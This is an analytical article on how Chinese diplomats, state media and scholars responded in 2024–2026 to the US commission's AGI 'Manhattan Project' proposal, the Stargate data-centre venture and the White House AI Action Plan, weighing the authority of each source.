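# Chinese official and media reactions to US plans for AGI and AI dominance, 2024–2025

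## What did Washington propose, and who speaks for China?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and successive American administrations have treated staying ahead of China in it as a matter of national security. Three American announcements stated that aim in unusually stark terms. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all mental tasks. In January 2025 a group of companies unveiled a $500 billion data-centre venture at the White House, and in July the Trump administration published a strategy for global dominance in AI. Chinese diplomats, newspapers and scholars reacted to all three. How much their reactions reveal about the Chinese government depends on who was writing. The Communist Party or the state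 owns most of the Chinese outlets that foreigners quote, but few of the articles in them state government policy.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. They hold hearings, travel, take briefings and make recommendations, but they cannot spend money, make rules or oblige Congress to vote on anything. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, noted the commission's reputation for hawkish proposals.

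On 19 November 2024 the commission sent Congress a 793-page report with 32 recommendations. All twelve members had voted for it. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) identifies ten recommendations as the most important, and the first is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The name invokes the nuclear analogy, the idea that the first country to have AGI gains a decisive advantage over the rest.

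The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves of that sentence set different bars. A system that merely equalled people in every field would meet the first half. The second half demands a machine that beats the best human at everything, which many researchers would call superintelligence. The commission has kept the definition anyway, and a working paper of March 2026, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), repeats it. (The web version, on the USCC's *Recommendations* page, has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass". It is presumably a slip, though an unlucky one for translators.)

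The commission's proposal for an AGI programme included two fairly technical requests. The first was for multiyear contracting authority and the funding to go with it, so that the executive branch could sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies without needing a new decision each budget year. The second concerned the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under which the government can rate an order and the supplier must then fill it ahead of unrated ones. The commission wanted the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest in the system. Suppliers would then have to fill the programme's orders for AI chips before those of ordinary commercial customers.

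The commission proposed something closer to a very large procurement programme than to a secret laboratory. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, but under this proposal private companies would do the work, and Washington would pay them and give them priority. The recommendation includes no budget or date.

The commission also did little to show that China was in such a race. According to the key findings of the chapter behind the proposal, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, the United States and its partners have an advantage in advanced chips, and China's record across the main parts of the AI competition is mixed. None of the key findings mentions AGI, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The mismatch between the findings and the proposal is a weakness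 that any critic, Chinese or American, could point out.

Congress had not set up such a programme by late 2026, and the commissioners had turned to other proposals. Their top request in 2025 was for a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Their latest report, the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), makes 30 recommendations. Among those on AI, US-funded Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and certificates for chip exports.

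Washington's closest current equivalent to an AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up scientific research with AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026. It is a different kind of undertaking, though. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 separate projects in the first year, and the "super intelligence" in its title is meant for scientific use.

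### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced the Stargate Project alongside Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI's use, and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, provided the first equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners, and construction had already begun in Texas.

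The $500 billion figure was less firm than headlines suggested. Son said the partners would start with $100 billion and had a goal of $500 billion (Fortune, 2025). They announced no public funding. Trump endorsed the project, forecast 100,000 jobs, and promised executive orders to ensure the new data centres had enough electricity.

Stargate's partners wrote that the venture would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide a "strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. They also called it a critical step on the path to AGI. The money was private and two of the four funders were foreign, but the US president announced the venture and the partners used the language of defence policy. An observer in Beijing could reasonably have read Stargate as either business or government strategy.

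In September 2025 the companies behind Stargate added five sites. According to SoftBank (2025), this brought the project to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over the next three years, out of a full commitment of 10 gigawatts and $500 billion. A year later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed the New Mexico site as under construction. In July 2026 the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge said the project faced serious risks and had yet to prove itself, according to a Russian-language summary in ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026).

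OpenAI's proposed 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio could cost at least $500 billion, according to an estimate by The Information cited in The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026). At that price, the site alone would cost as much as the whole of Stargate as first announced. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a campus of that size from a SoftBank company in August 2026.

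### The AI Action Plan

The third document is the government's own AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which the White House published on 23 July 2025. It is 28 pages long, according to Andrews' *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Trump had ordered the plan in January, in an executive order that already cited the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

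The word "dominance" recurs in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's epigraph calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". They write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and collect the economic and military benefits, and they compare the contest to the space race. Unlike the commission's report of eight months earlier, the introduction does not mention AGI. It focuses on market share, infrastructure and standards, and on getting allies to build on American technology.

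Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted more than 90 actions in the plan. CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), the collection in which he wrote, puts the number of recommendations above 100, so the total evidently depends on how one divides the list. The actions fall under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most are domestic, such as loosening regulation, speeding up permits, expanding the power grid and training workers. Those that bear on China are in the third pillar, which covers exporting American AI to allies, enforcing export controls on computing power more tightly, and closing loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment.

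Matt Pearl, also of CSIS, found only two "relatively offhand" mentions of China in the plan and its accompanying orders. That understates how directly the plan addresses China. One section is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and another requires the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. But Pearl is still right that China is the motive for far more of the plan than the parts that mention it.

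Trump signed three executive orders the same day. The first uses federal financial support to promote exports of "full-stack" packages of American hardware, software, data systems, security and applications. The second speeds up permits for data centres with at least $500 million in committed capital and opens federal land to them. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns the political slant of models that federal agencies buy. The orders direct executive branch agencies to act, whereas the plan only recommends actions for the administration to take.

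Global dominance was still the declared goal on the administration's *AI Action Plan* website in mid-2026. But on 29 September, weeks after dismissing AI safety warnings as a "hoax", Trump signed an accord with the heads of the top AI companies on the safety of the most advanced models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Of the three, only the Action Plan is US government policy. The Manhattan Project proposal has the least authority, although its language is the most alarming. A Chinese commentator who presents it as a US government decision makes the same mistake as an American who quotes a Global Times column as the Chinese government's view.

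### The Chinese voices, in order of authority

Speeches by the top leaders and formal government documents carry the most authority. These documents include the Global AI Governance Action Plan, the 13 points that China issued in Shanghai three days after the American plan. Foreign Ministry spokespersons rank next. They take questions from Chinese and foreign reporters at regular briefings in Beijing, and the ministry publishes the transcripts. What a spokesperson says there is China's position, so the ministry's replies on the American moves carry more weight than anything in the press. But spokespersons mostly respond to what reporters happen to ask, often in stock phrases, so the lack of a statement may only mean that no reporter asked.

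The next sources are People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and Xinhua, the state news agency under the State Council, China's cabinet. For both, the form of an article matters as much as which outlet published it. An unsigned editorial, or a commentary under a house pen name such as People's Daily's "Zhong Sheng" (which sounds like a contraction of "voice of China"), gives the institution's own position. A Xinhua dispatch reporting what Trump announced is just news, and is mainly of interest for what the agency chose to include.

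China Daily ranks a little lower. It is the state's English-language newspaper, supervised by the party's publicity department and written for foreigners. Its editorials are a good guide to the case Beijing wants to make abroad, but less so to what officials tell one another.

The Global Times and its Chinese edition, Huanqiu Shibao, belong to the People's Daily group but are more commercial and much more combative than the parent paper, and they regularly make stronger statements than any diplomat would. Many foreign readers nevertheless treat them as interchangeable with the People's Daily. The two editions have different readers and do not always carry the same articles, so we can't assume that readers of one saw a piece published in the other.

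Signed opinion pieces appear in all these outlets and are the easiest to misread. The author is typically a professor, a retired officer or a think-tank researcher who cannot commit the state to anything. Editors can run a different argument the following week, and China Daily prints a disclaimer under outside contributions. But each piece has passed an editor whose career depends on the party. Xi Jinping told the main state media in 2016 that they must bear the party's surname, and the party guides editors on what to stress and what to leave alone. Publication therefore shows that a view was acceptable on that subject at that time, but not that anyone in government holds it. The authorities can also let a columnist try out a harsher line and easily disown it later.

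Commercial sites outside the state system must obey the censors but have no standing to speak for anybody. Guancha, a nationalist site in Shanghai, is typical. In August 2026 it covered a new paper from the American commission under a headline that begins, roughly, "Just back from China, a US congressional body starts clamouring". *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) largely retells a Reuters story in loaded language, saying that the commission "hypes" its findings and that its vice-chair "inexplicably" complains of a cold reception on a visit to China in July. The piece quotes no Chinese official. For Beijing's opinion of the commission, it relies on Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, who said that the Chinese side regards it as a participant in policy and not as a neutral fact-finder. That is probably right, but it is an outsider's judgement in a private outlet, not a statement by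 Beijing.

Think-tank papers are hard to place on the same scale. As public statements they commit nobody, and in that sense they belong at the bottom. Their authors may nevertheless have more influence on policy than any newspaper columnist, because the larger institutes also write reports for officials that the public never sees. It helps to know whom each one works for:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development. Its natural subjects are industrial policy, chips and the software business.
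- CICIR, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, although the institute does not advertise the connection.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which reports directly to the State Council, has its own policy institute, the Institutes of Science and Development.
- CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy, is part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and its director in these years, Da Wei, had earlier spent much of his career at CICIR.

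CISS is based at a university, and its scholars meet American counterparts regularly and write more freely than a ministry's own staff, but they still have ties to the government. CCID and CICIR have powerful parent ministries, but an article signed by one of their researchers does not necessarily reflect the ministry's views. The advice that the ministry actually received may have been quite different.

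## What did the Foreign Ministry say?

The Foreign Ministry said very little about the three American announcements. Only the AI Action Plan comes up in its published transcripts from the days around them, and the spokesman responded to it in two bland sentences. In the same period, he and his colleagues denounced other American moves at length, including a rule on AI chips. The contrast gives some idea of what the ministry considers worth a protest, but its silence on the other two announcements is harder to interpret.

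### Two sentences on the AI Action Plan

On 24 July 2025, the day after the White House published the plan, a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked for a comment on it at the ministry's regular briefing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025). (Its transcript titles differ only in the name and date, so a date is enough to identify the others.) The reporter described the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and stay ahead of China, and mentioned Trump's complaint that American technology companies had built factories in China.

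In his full answer, 41 words in the English version, Guo Jiakun called on everyone to work together so that AI develops in an open and inclusive way, "for good and for all". He said the emphasis should be on sharing the dividends of AI and developing together, not on "confrontation and competition".

Guo did not mention the plan, Trump or the United States, and he did not respond to the remark about factories. His phrase "confrontation and competition" was an implied criticism, since Washington had just declared itself in a race. He could have objected more directly to much of the plan, such as the tighter enforcement of chip controls and the section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

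His wording was not new either. Xi Jinping had told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that countries should cooperate on AI to make sure it "is for good and for all", according to the ministry's transcript of 19 November 2024, which by coincidence was the day the American commission published its call for an AGI programme. Guo was giving AFP China's standing line on AI in general, and he had already used much of it earlier in the briefing. The session opened with an announcement that Premier Li Qiang would speak at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two days later, and the state broadcaster CCTV then asked what China expected of the event. In a two-paragraph answer, Guo announced the theme, "Global Solidarity in the AI Era", and said representatives from more than 40 countries and international organisations would attend. AFP's question about the American plan came second from last.

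### Silence on the commission and on Stargate

The commission released its report on 19 November 2024, after that day's briefing in Beijing had ended, so the ministry's first chance to comment came a day later. The transcript of 20 November contains seven questions, on topics ranging from Russia's revised nuclear doctrine to the trial of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and none concerns the commission. Reuters had covered the AGI proposal within hours of the report's release. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong and Martina, 2024) quoted no Chinese official, and the agency's Beijing correspondent asked the ministry the next day about a possible Pakistani military offensive.

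The transcripts of 22, 25 and 27 November do not mention the proposal either. They do not cover the ministry's 26 November briefing, where someone may have raised it.

*Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (Wu, 2024) contains no question about AGI or the commission's report, which had recommended a programme named after the atomic bomb project nine days earlier. At the briefing, which the Defence Ministry holds once a month, spokesman Senior Colonel Wu Qian answered questions about remarks by a NATO admiral, the American commander in the Pacific and the Canadian defence minister. He accused American officials of a "zero-sum mindset and Cold War mentality".

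Two months later, reporters did not ask the Foreign Ministry about Stargate either. On 22 January 2025 its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, took 16 questions, on subjects including tariffs, the Panama Canal and whether China had changed the way it writes Marco Rubio's name. Bloomberg's reporter mentioned Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had just helped Trump launch Stargate, but only as a possible buyer of TikTok. The transcripts of 23 and 24 January also contain no questions about the venture. The Chinese embassy in Washington, which often sends comments to American newspapers, does not seem to have made a statement on Stargate or the AI Action Plan, although a comment emailed to a single reporter would be easy to miss.

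Silence is evidence only to the extent that we would have expected a comment. There was little reason to expect the ministry to say much about Stargate, in which private companies proposed to spend their own money on data centres in the United States. The commission's proposal is a better test, because it named China as the rival and used the name of a weapons programme.

The transcripts may also be incomplete, because the ministry edits them. At the end of the text for 22 November 2024, it added a question about Taiwan "raised after the press conference", without saying who had raised it. It also removes questions. When Foreign Minister Qin Gang vanished from public view in 2023, foreign correspondents noticed that their questions about him were missing from the official record. The ministry also posts Chinese and English versions separately, so an exchange missing from the English version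 may still appear in the Chinese one. But the questions about Qin embarrassed the ministry, and a question about an American AI programme probably would not have. It is more likely that no reporter asked one than that the ministry deleted it.

Although no reporter asked, the ministry has some control over the questions it gets. Chinese state outlets ask many of the questions at these briefings, and foreign observers generally assume that the outlets arrange some of them with the ministry beforehand. On 22 November 2024 the Global Times asked about American visa restrictions on Hong Kong officials, and on 27 November Xinhua asked about a critical statement by the G7. Each question allowed the spokesperson to give a long rebuttal. If the ministry had wanted to denounce an AGI Manhattan Project, it could easily have found someone to ask about it, or posted an answer after the briefing. Its silence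 therefore suggests that it did not think the proposal worth a public statement. The transcripts do not show what officials thought of it in private.

### What the ministry did protest against

The ministry can be very sharp about AI. In the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued new export controls on AI technology, which gave countries different levels of access depending on their relations with Washington. When China News Service, a state agency, asked about the controls on 14 January 2025, Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China" and of splitting the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy". He said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress, and he spoke of widespread concern about a "new tech Cold War". He turned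 to openness and AI that benefits everyone only in his last paragraph. His July answer to AFP was about one-seventh as long and covered only those last themes.

Later in the January briefing, an AFP reporter told Guo that Biden had just said China would never surpass the United States. Guo did not dispute the claim. He replied that relations had gone through ups and downs but had remained stable on the whole, and he recalled the advice Xi had given Biden when they last met. The closest he came to a rebuke was a reference to China's countermeasures against America's "wrong actions". The obvious difference between Biden's boast and his administration's chip rule, which Guo had addressed earlier in the briefing, is that the rule directly affected China.

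The Foreign Ministry also responds quickly to accusations against China, even when they come in documents that change nothing. On 19 December 2024 AFP asked about the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, which described widespread corruption in the armed forces. Lin Jian, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, did not address the corruption. He called the report biased, said it was meant to justify America's desire to "maintain military supremacy", and urged Washington to give up its "Cold War mentality and hegemonic way of thinking". The Defence Ministry also criticised the report two days later, according to Xinhua's *Defense ministry slams US report on Chinese military development* (2024).

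Four days after Lin's reply, Mao Ning said that the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a different congressional body, had no credibility at all (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams US report which smears 'One Country, Two Systems'*, 2024). The commission had accused Beijing of growing interference in Hong Kong and Macao. So a congressional commission's inability to make policy does not stop the ministry from responding to it.

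The Hong Kong government condemned the report containing the AGI proposal on 20 November 2024, but for its "groundless attacks, slanders and smears" on the territory. The Foreign Ministry did not mention the report at its briefing that day. The ministry's office in Hong Kong has protested against an annual report by the commission on similar grounds, according to The Standard's *Beijing's Hong Kong office slams US report for smearing one country two systems*. Chinese officials evidently read the commission's reports, but they published no objection to its plan for an American AGI programme.

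A possible explanation is that the ministry protests against measures and accusations aimed at China, but not against American ambitions alone. Guo did attack America's wish for supremacy in January 2025, and Lin did so in December, but Guo presented it as the motive for a chip rule and Lin as the motive for a hostile report. The ministry seems to treat American ambition as something that makes such actions worse.

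The AI Action Plan does not fit this explanation well, because it contained both measures and accusations, including the chip controls and the testing of Chinese models for party propaganda. These were arguably only recommendations, but the ministry has sometimes responded before a final decision. When Reuters asked on 25 November 2024 about export restrictions that Washington was expected to announce the following week, Mao Ning condemned "malicious attempts to block and suppress China". In December, after a newspaper reported that Washington was considering a ban on TP-Link, a Chinese router maker, Lin Jian promised "resolute measures".

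Guo's restraint was probably due partly to the wording of AFP's question. The reporter asked about dominance and factories, not export controls, and Guo stayed within the question. If asked about chips, he might have answered more as he did in January. But spokespersons often go beyond what they are asked, so there may have been other reasons for his restraint.

### Trade talks and the Shanghai conference

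Guo may have avoided a quarrel over the strategy document partly because trade talks were close. On the day of his reply, the newsletter Sinocism noted that Beijing had confirmed talks with the Americans in Stockholm from 27 to 30 July (Bishop, 2025). The ministry had been polite to the Trump administration from its first days. On 22 January Mao Ning blamed sanctions over a hacking case on "the Biden administration", and two days later she spoke of the two countries' "huge common interests". Biden's officials were about to leave office when Guo and Lin attacked them, so harsh words carried little risk for China.

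In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens and were subsidising cheap technology for export. According to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance's remarks* (2025), Guo responded that China took AI safety seriously, helped developing countries and favoured open-source technology. He then objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. AFP's *China says opposes 'politicising' technology after Vance's AI warning* (2025) used the objection to politicisation in its headline.

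Guo's answer to Vance was more pointed than his reply on the AI Action Plan but much milder than the one on the chip rule. It made no mention of malice or supremacy. The change of administration seems to have softened the ministry's tone, but the ministry still objected when an American official criticised China.

Chinese officials criticised US chip controls even while trade diplomacy was under way. In 2025, after Trump accused China of violating a preliminary trade deal, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, complained of America's "abuse" of semiconductor controls and called for an end to "discriminatory restrictions" (Jain, 2025, *China Complains Of 'Abuse' Of Chip Controls*). A wish to protect the talks also cannot explain the silence of November 2024, because the ministry condemned the Biden administration's expected export restrictions that same week.

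The approaching conference in Shanghai explains Guo's choice of words better than the trade talks do. He had just invited the world to a meeting about solidarity and sharing the benefits of AI. That already contrasted with an American plan for dominance, and a tirade would have weakened the contrast. His answer to AFP repeats several ideas from his answer to CCTV, including inclusive development and the dividends of AI. But the conference explains only his restraint in July 2025. He also left Biden's boast unchallenged in January, when there was no such event to protect.

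The evidence from these months favours the explanation that the ministry does not protest against American ambitions as such, and that it took its July phrases from the conference. But there are only a handful of cases, and the trade talks and the conference fell in the same week of July 2025, so that month alone is not enough to tell the possible motives apart.

### Harsher language in 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology chief, was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan. In April 2026 he accused Chinese entities of large-scale efforts to steal American AI technology and promised steps to protect American innovation, according to News Central TV's *China Rejects US Claims of AI Theft Allegations*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded the next day. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*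 (2026) quotes him as calling the claims "utterly groundless" and urging Washington to discard its bias and "stop technological coercion".

Guo had responded to Kratsios's declaration of a race for global dominance with a remark about common development. In April 2026, however, he answered the accusation of theft by attacking the United States directly. Trump was planning to visit China in May, as Newsweek (2026) noted in an interview with the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, so upcoming diplomacy was not enough to keep the ministry mild.

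The two presidents then agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and the softer language returned for a while. On 5 June Mao Ning answered a general question about AI much as Guo had answered AFP the previous summer, saying that AI did not belong exclusively to major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) also reports that she looked ahead to that year's conference in Shanghai.

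Both sides soon returned to harsher language. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. American officials accused Chinese firms of building their models by "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another, and threatened investigations and sanctions. On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) responded that the American practices had no factual or legal basis and were "a typical form of AI hegemonism".

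The English wording of that phrase, often shortened to "AI hegemony", varies slightly by translation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates it as "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". The official English sounds like a criticism of a whole doctrine, whereas CSET's version describes a particular act. The spokesperson was talking about threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. The idea had already appeared in Chinese diplomacy in 2024, when Lin Jian complained of America's "hegemonic way of thinking" about military matters.

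The argument behind the word had changed more. In January 2025 Guo had presented China as one of the developing countries that Washington was shutting out, but in July 2026 the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson presented it as a competitor that had caught up. The spokesperson said that Chinese models appeared very soon after the leading American ones and that some were already ahead in certain abilities. Many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to them.

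CSET points out a tension in this defence, because the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that everyone does it. Both claims can be true, but if everyone distils, the ministry has less need to deny it. The release dates don't rule out distillation, because a company could distil parts of a rival's earlier model and still publish its own soon after the rival's next one.

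By September American officials were making the accusation formally, and the Commerce Ministry had hardened its language again. On 9 September its spokesperson called the American announcements further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, and in the same statement offered constructive talks under the presidents' agreement.

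The Foreign Ministry had not necessarily become harsher along with the Commerce Ministry. The Commerce Ministry takes the lead on trade restrictions, and Guo began his January 2025 answer on the chip rule by referring reporters to it. Like Guo in that answer, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson cited American hegemony to explain an action against Chinese companies. Chinese officials did not object to the AI Action Plan or its goal of global dominance in any of these 2026 statements.

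## How did China's press read the call for an AGI Manhattan Project?

The Foreign Ministry did not comment on the commission's proposal, but two articles in China's English-language state media discussed it. China Daily published the first, which was mostly about trade, nine days after the commission's report. On 30 December 2024 the Global Times ran a column whose headline accuses Washington of wanting dominance, although the column itself recommends that other countries adopt much of the American approach. Neither article warns of an AI arms race or disputes the claim that China was racing to AGI.

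### China Daily on a hostile report

In *US report on China slammed*, Xu and Yang (2024) covered the commission's whole report for China Daily. They wrote that it put more pressure on China over Beijing's "core interests and red lines", and they singled out its recommendations to pursue the AGI programme and to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), the status that gives Chinese goods the same low American tariffs as goods from most other countries.

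Xu and Yang gave far more space to trade than to AGI. They explained that Chinese goods could face a baseline tariff of at least 35 percent without PNTR, and that the commission also wanted to end the duty exemption for parcels worth less than $800. They quoted the AGI recommendation but did not explain what AGI is or how the programme would work.

The article's only comment on the AGI programme came from an American, Anthony Moretti, who teaches communication at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania. He said Washington now treated almost everything technological from China as a threat, which left it "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". He also argued that products made anywhere in the world collect data, a point that has little to do with AGI.

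The only Chinese scholar in the China Daily article, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed trade but not the AGI programme. Yang objected to the tariffs, saying that ending PNTR would break World Trade Organization rules, push up American inflation and leave the United States short of substitutes for Chinese suppliers.

China Daily led with trade status, but so did the Associated Press, so this emphasis doesn't show that China Daily was trying to bury the AGI proposal. The AP report, Tang (2024), *Congressional panel urges toughing the US-China trade relationship*, notes that prominent Republicans such as Marco Rubio had already made similar moves on trade. Higher tariffs were a real prospect with Trump about to return to office, whereas an AGI programme was an unfunded idea.

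### A CCID column in the Global Times

The headline of Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) suggests a denunciation. The longer response in the article came from an expert at CCID, the research institute under China's industry ministry.

The author sees two aims in the plan. The first is to keep America's technological dominance by pooling resources and getting disciplines to work together, which would bring breakthroughs in computer science, neuroscience and engineering. The second is economic. The author says AGI would raise productivity, create new services and boost related industries such as cloud computing and big data, giving the United States a leading position for decades.

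The column then predicts much more government money for basic and applied AI research, perhaps through dedicated funds that would also pay for industrialisation and training, along with strategies to deal with competitors. This was a rather Chinese picture of US policy. The column doesn't mention the commission's requests for long-term contracts with private companies and priority in the supply of chips. The forecast of more research money looked wrong at first. A year later, a scholar at another Chinese institute listed the Trump administration's cuts to federal research funding among the main obstacles to its AI plans.

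After conceding that the initiative's prospects "remain unclear", the author draws three lessons from it:

- Technological innovation is a strategic priority. The American initiative is "a call to action for other nations" to treat it as a driver of national development.
- Advanced technology needs long-term planning, with government and private companies working together and investing steadily.
- Big problems require concentrated resources. The Manhattan Project succeeded because it mobilised the best scientists and engineers, so governments facing major technological challenges should coordinate people, materials and money in the same way.

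The column is closer to approval than to protest. The author mentions the United States' wish to stay dominant as an explanation, not a complaint, and uses none of the usual vocabulary about hegemony, zero-sum thinking or the Cold War. Apart from one sentence of history, the column also leaves out the nuclear analogy, presenting the Manhattan Project as a triumph of management and AGI as a tool for "automated production" and "intelligent decision support". The author does not consider whether the first country to have AGI could coerce the others, or whether AGI would be safe.

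The column's headline is much angrier than its text, possibly because editors usually write a newspaper's headlines. Anyone who collected Chinese reactions by headline would classify the column as a routine attack on American dominance.

A researcher at a Chinese government institute probably drew the lesson about concentrated resources easily, because party leaders have long described the ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings as a strength of China's system. They often cite China's atomic bomb as an example. An American commission had now recommended something similar, which the researcher could treat as confirmation. Other government researchers also looked for lessons in American projects. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), for example, did so with Stargate in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a paper written for the science ministry.

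The column is wrong, though, to say that "through this initiative" the United States has made AI a cornerstone of national strategy. A commission had only asked Congress to act. The mistake makes the American example seem more impressive and the call to action more urgent.

### Coverage in Chinese

Huanqiu Shibao, Guancha and Xinhua do not appear to have published any commentary in Chinese on the AGI proposal in the last weeks of 2024, although any of them may have carried a short news item. The closest articles came later and were written in response to other events.

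In June 2025 Huanqiu Shibao asked three scholars about an American plan to quadruple nuclear power capacity, which a US politician had promoted as a way to win an "AI duel" with China. Wang Yong of Peking University called the duel a misleading narrative. He said the two economies complement each other, since America leads in chip design and algorithms while China has strong manufacturing and a large market, and he proposed joint work on reactors and AI standards. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, was more critical, writing that American strategists had never given up Cold War thinking and that politicians used competition with China as a pretext for their own goals.

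Although the round table argued against the "duel", its third contributor, Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University, took the competition for granted. He described the two countries as chasing each other in AI research, infrastructure and talent, with the United States still somewhat ahead. He focused mainly on whether America could build the reactors, given that its latest nuclear project had cost more than twice its original budget. None of the three scholars mentioned AGI.

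Huanqiu Shibao also made the argument through American commentary. In September 2025 it published *美媒:美对华鹰派为何热衷谈AI*, a translation of a Foreign Policy article, Palmer (2025), that begins with Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin's call for a Manhattan Project on AI. James Palmer replied that AI was not the most important part of the technological contest, because China was pulling ahead in batteries, solar power and electric cars. He thought American hawks preferred to talk about AI because it was one of the few fields where they could still claim a lead. He also thought large language models were overhyped, a claim that looks weaker now.

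These pieces are more critical of Washington than the CCID column, and Wang and Xiao reject the idea of a race, which the CCID author had accepted. We can't attribute the difference to language alone, because the CCID author was writing about a proposal to organise research, while the round table was about a politician's slogan.

Guancha was harsher still in its August 2026 article on the commission, sneering about "hype". But the article also gave its readers a fairly flattering picture of China. Its headline has the Americans complaining that China holds all the advantages and that "we have to do it too", and the text relays the commission's finding that China is systematically gathering industrial data that American AI companies cannot get from the open internet.

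### Was China racing to AGI?

The commission's proposal assumed that the US had a rival in developing AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that China was racing towards AGI. He told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That may be a good reason to want to be first, but it is not evidence of what China was doing.

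The best-known objection came from the American journalist Garrison Lovely on the day the report appeared. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommend racing to build it. He asked why the report didn't include solid evidence for Helberg's claim if there was any. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

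Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which was never a product, and described the company OpenAI as a model. These errors are embarrassing in a document about AI policy, but they are irrelevant to the question of Chinese intentions. His charge that the evidence was missing is much stronger, and the commission's own key findings support it.

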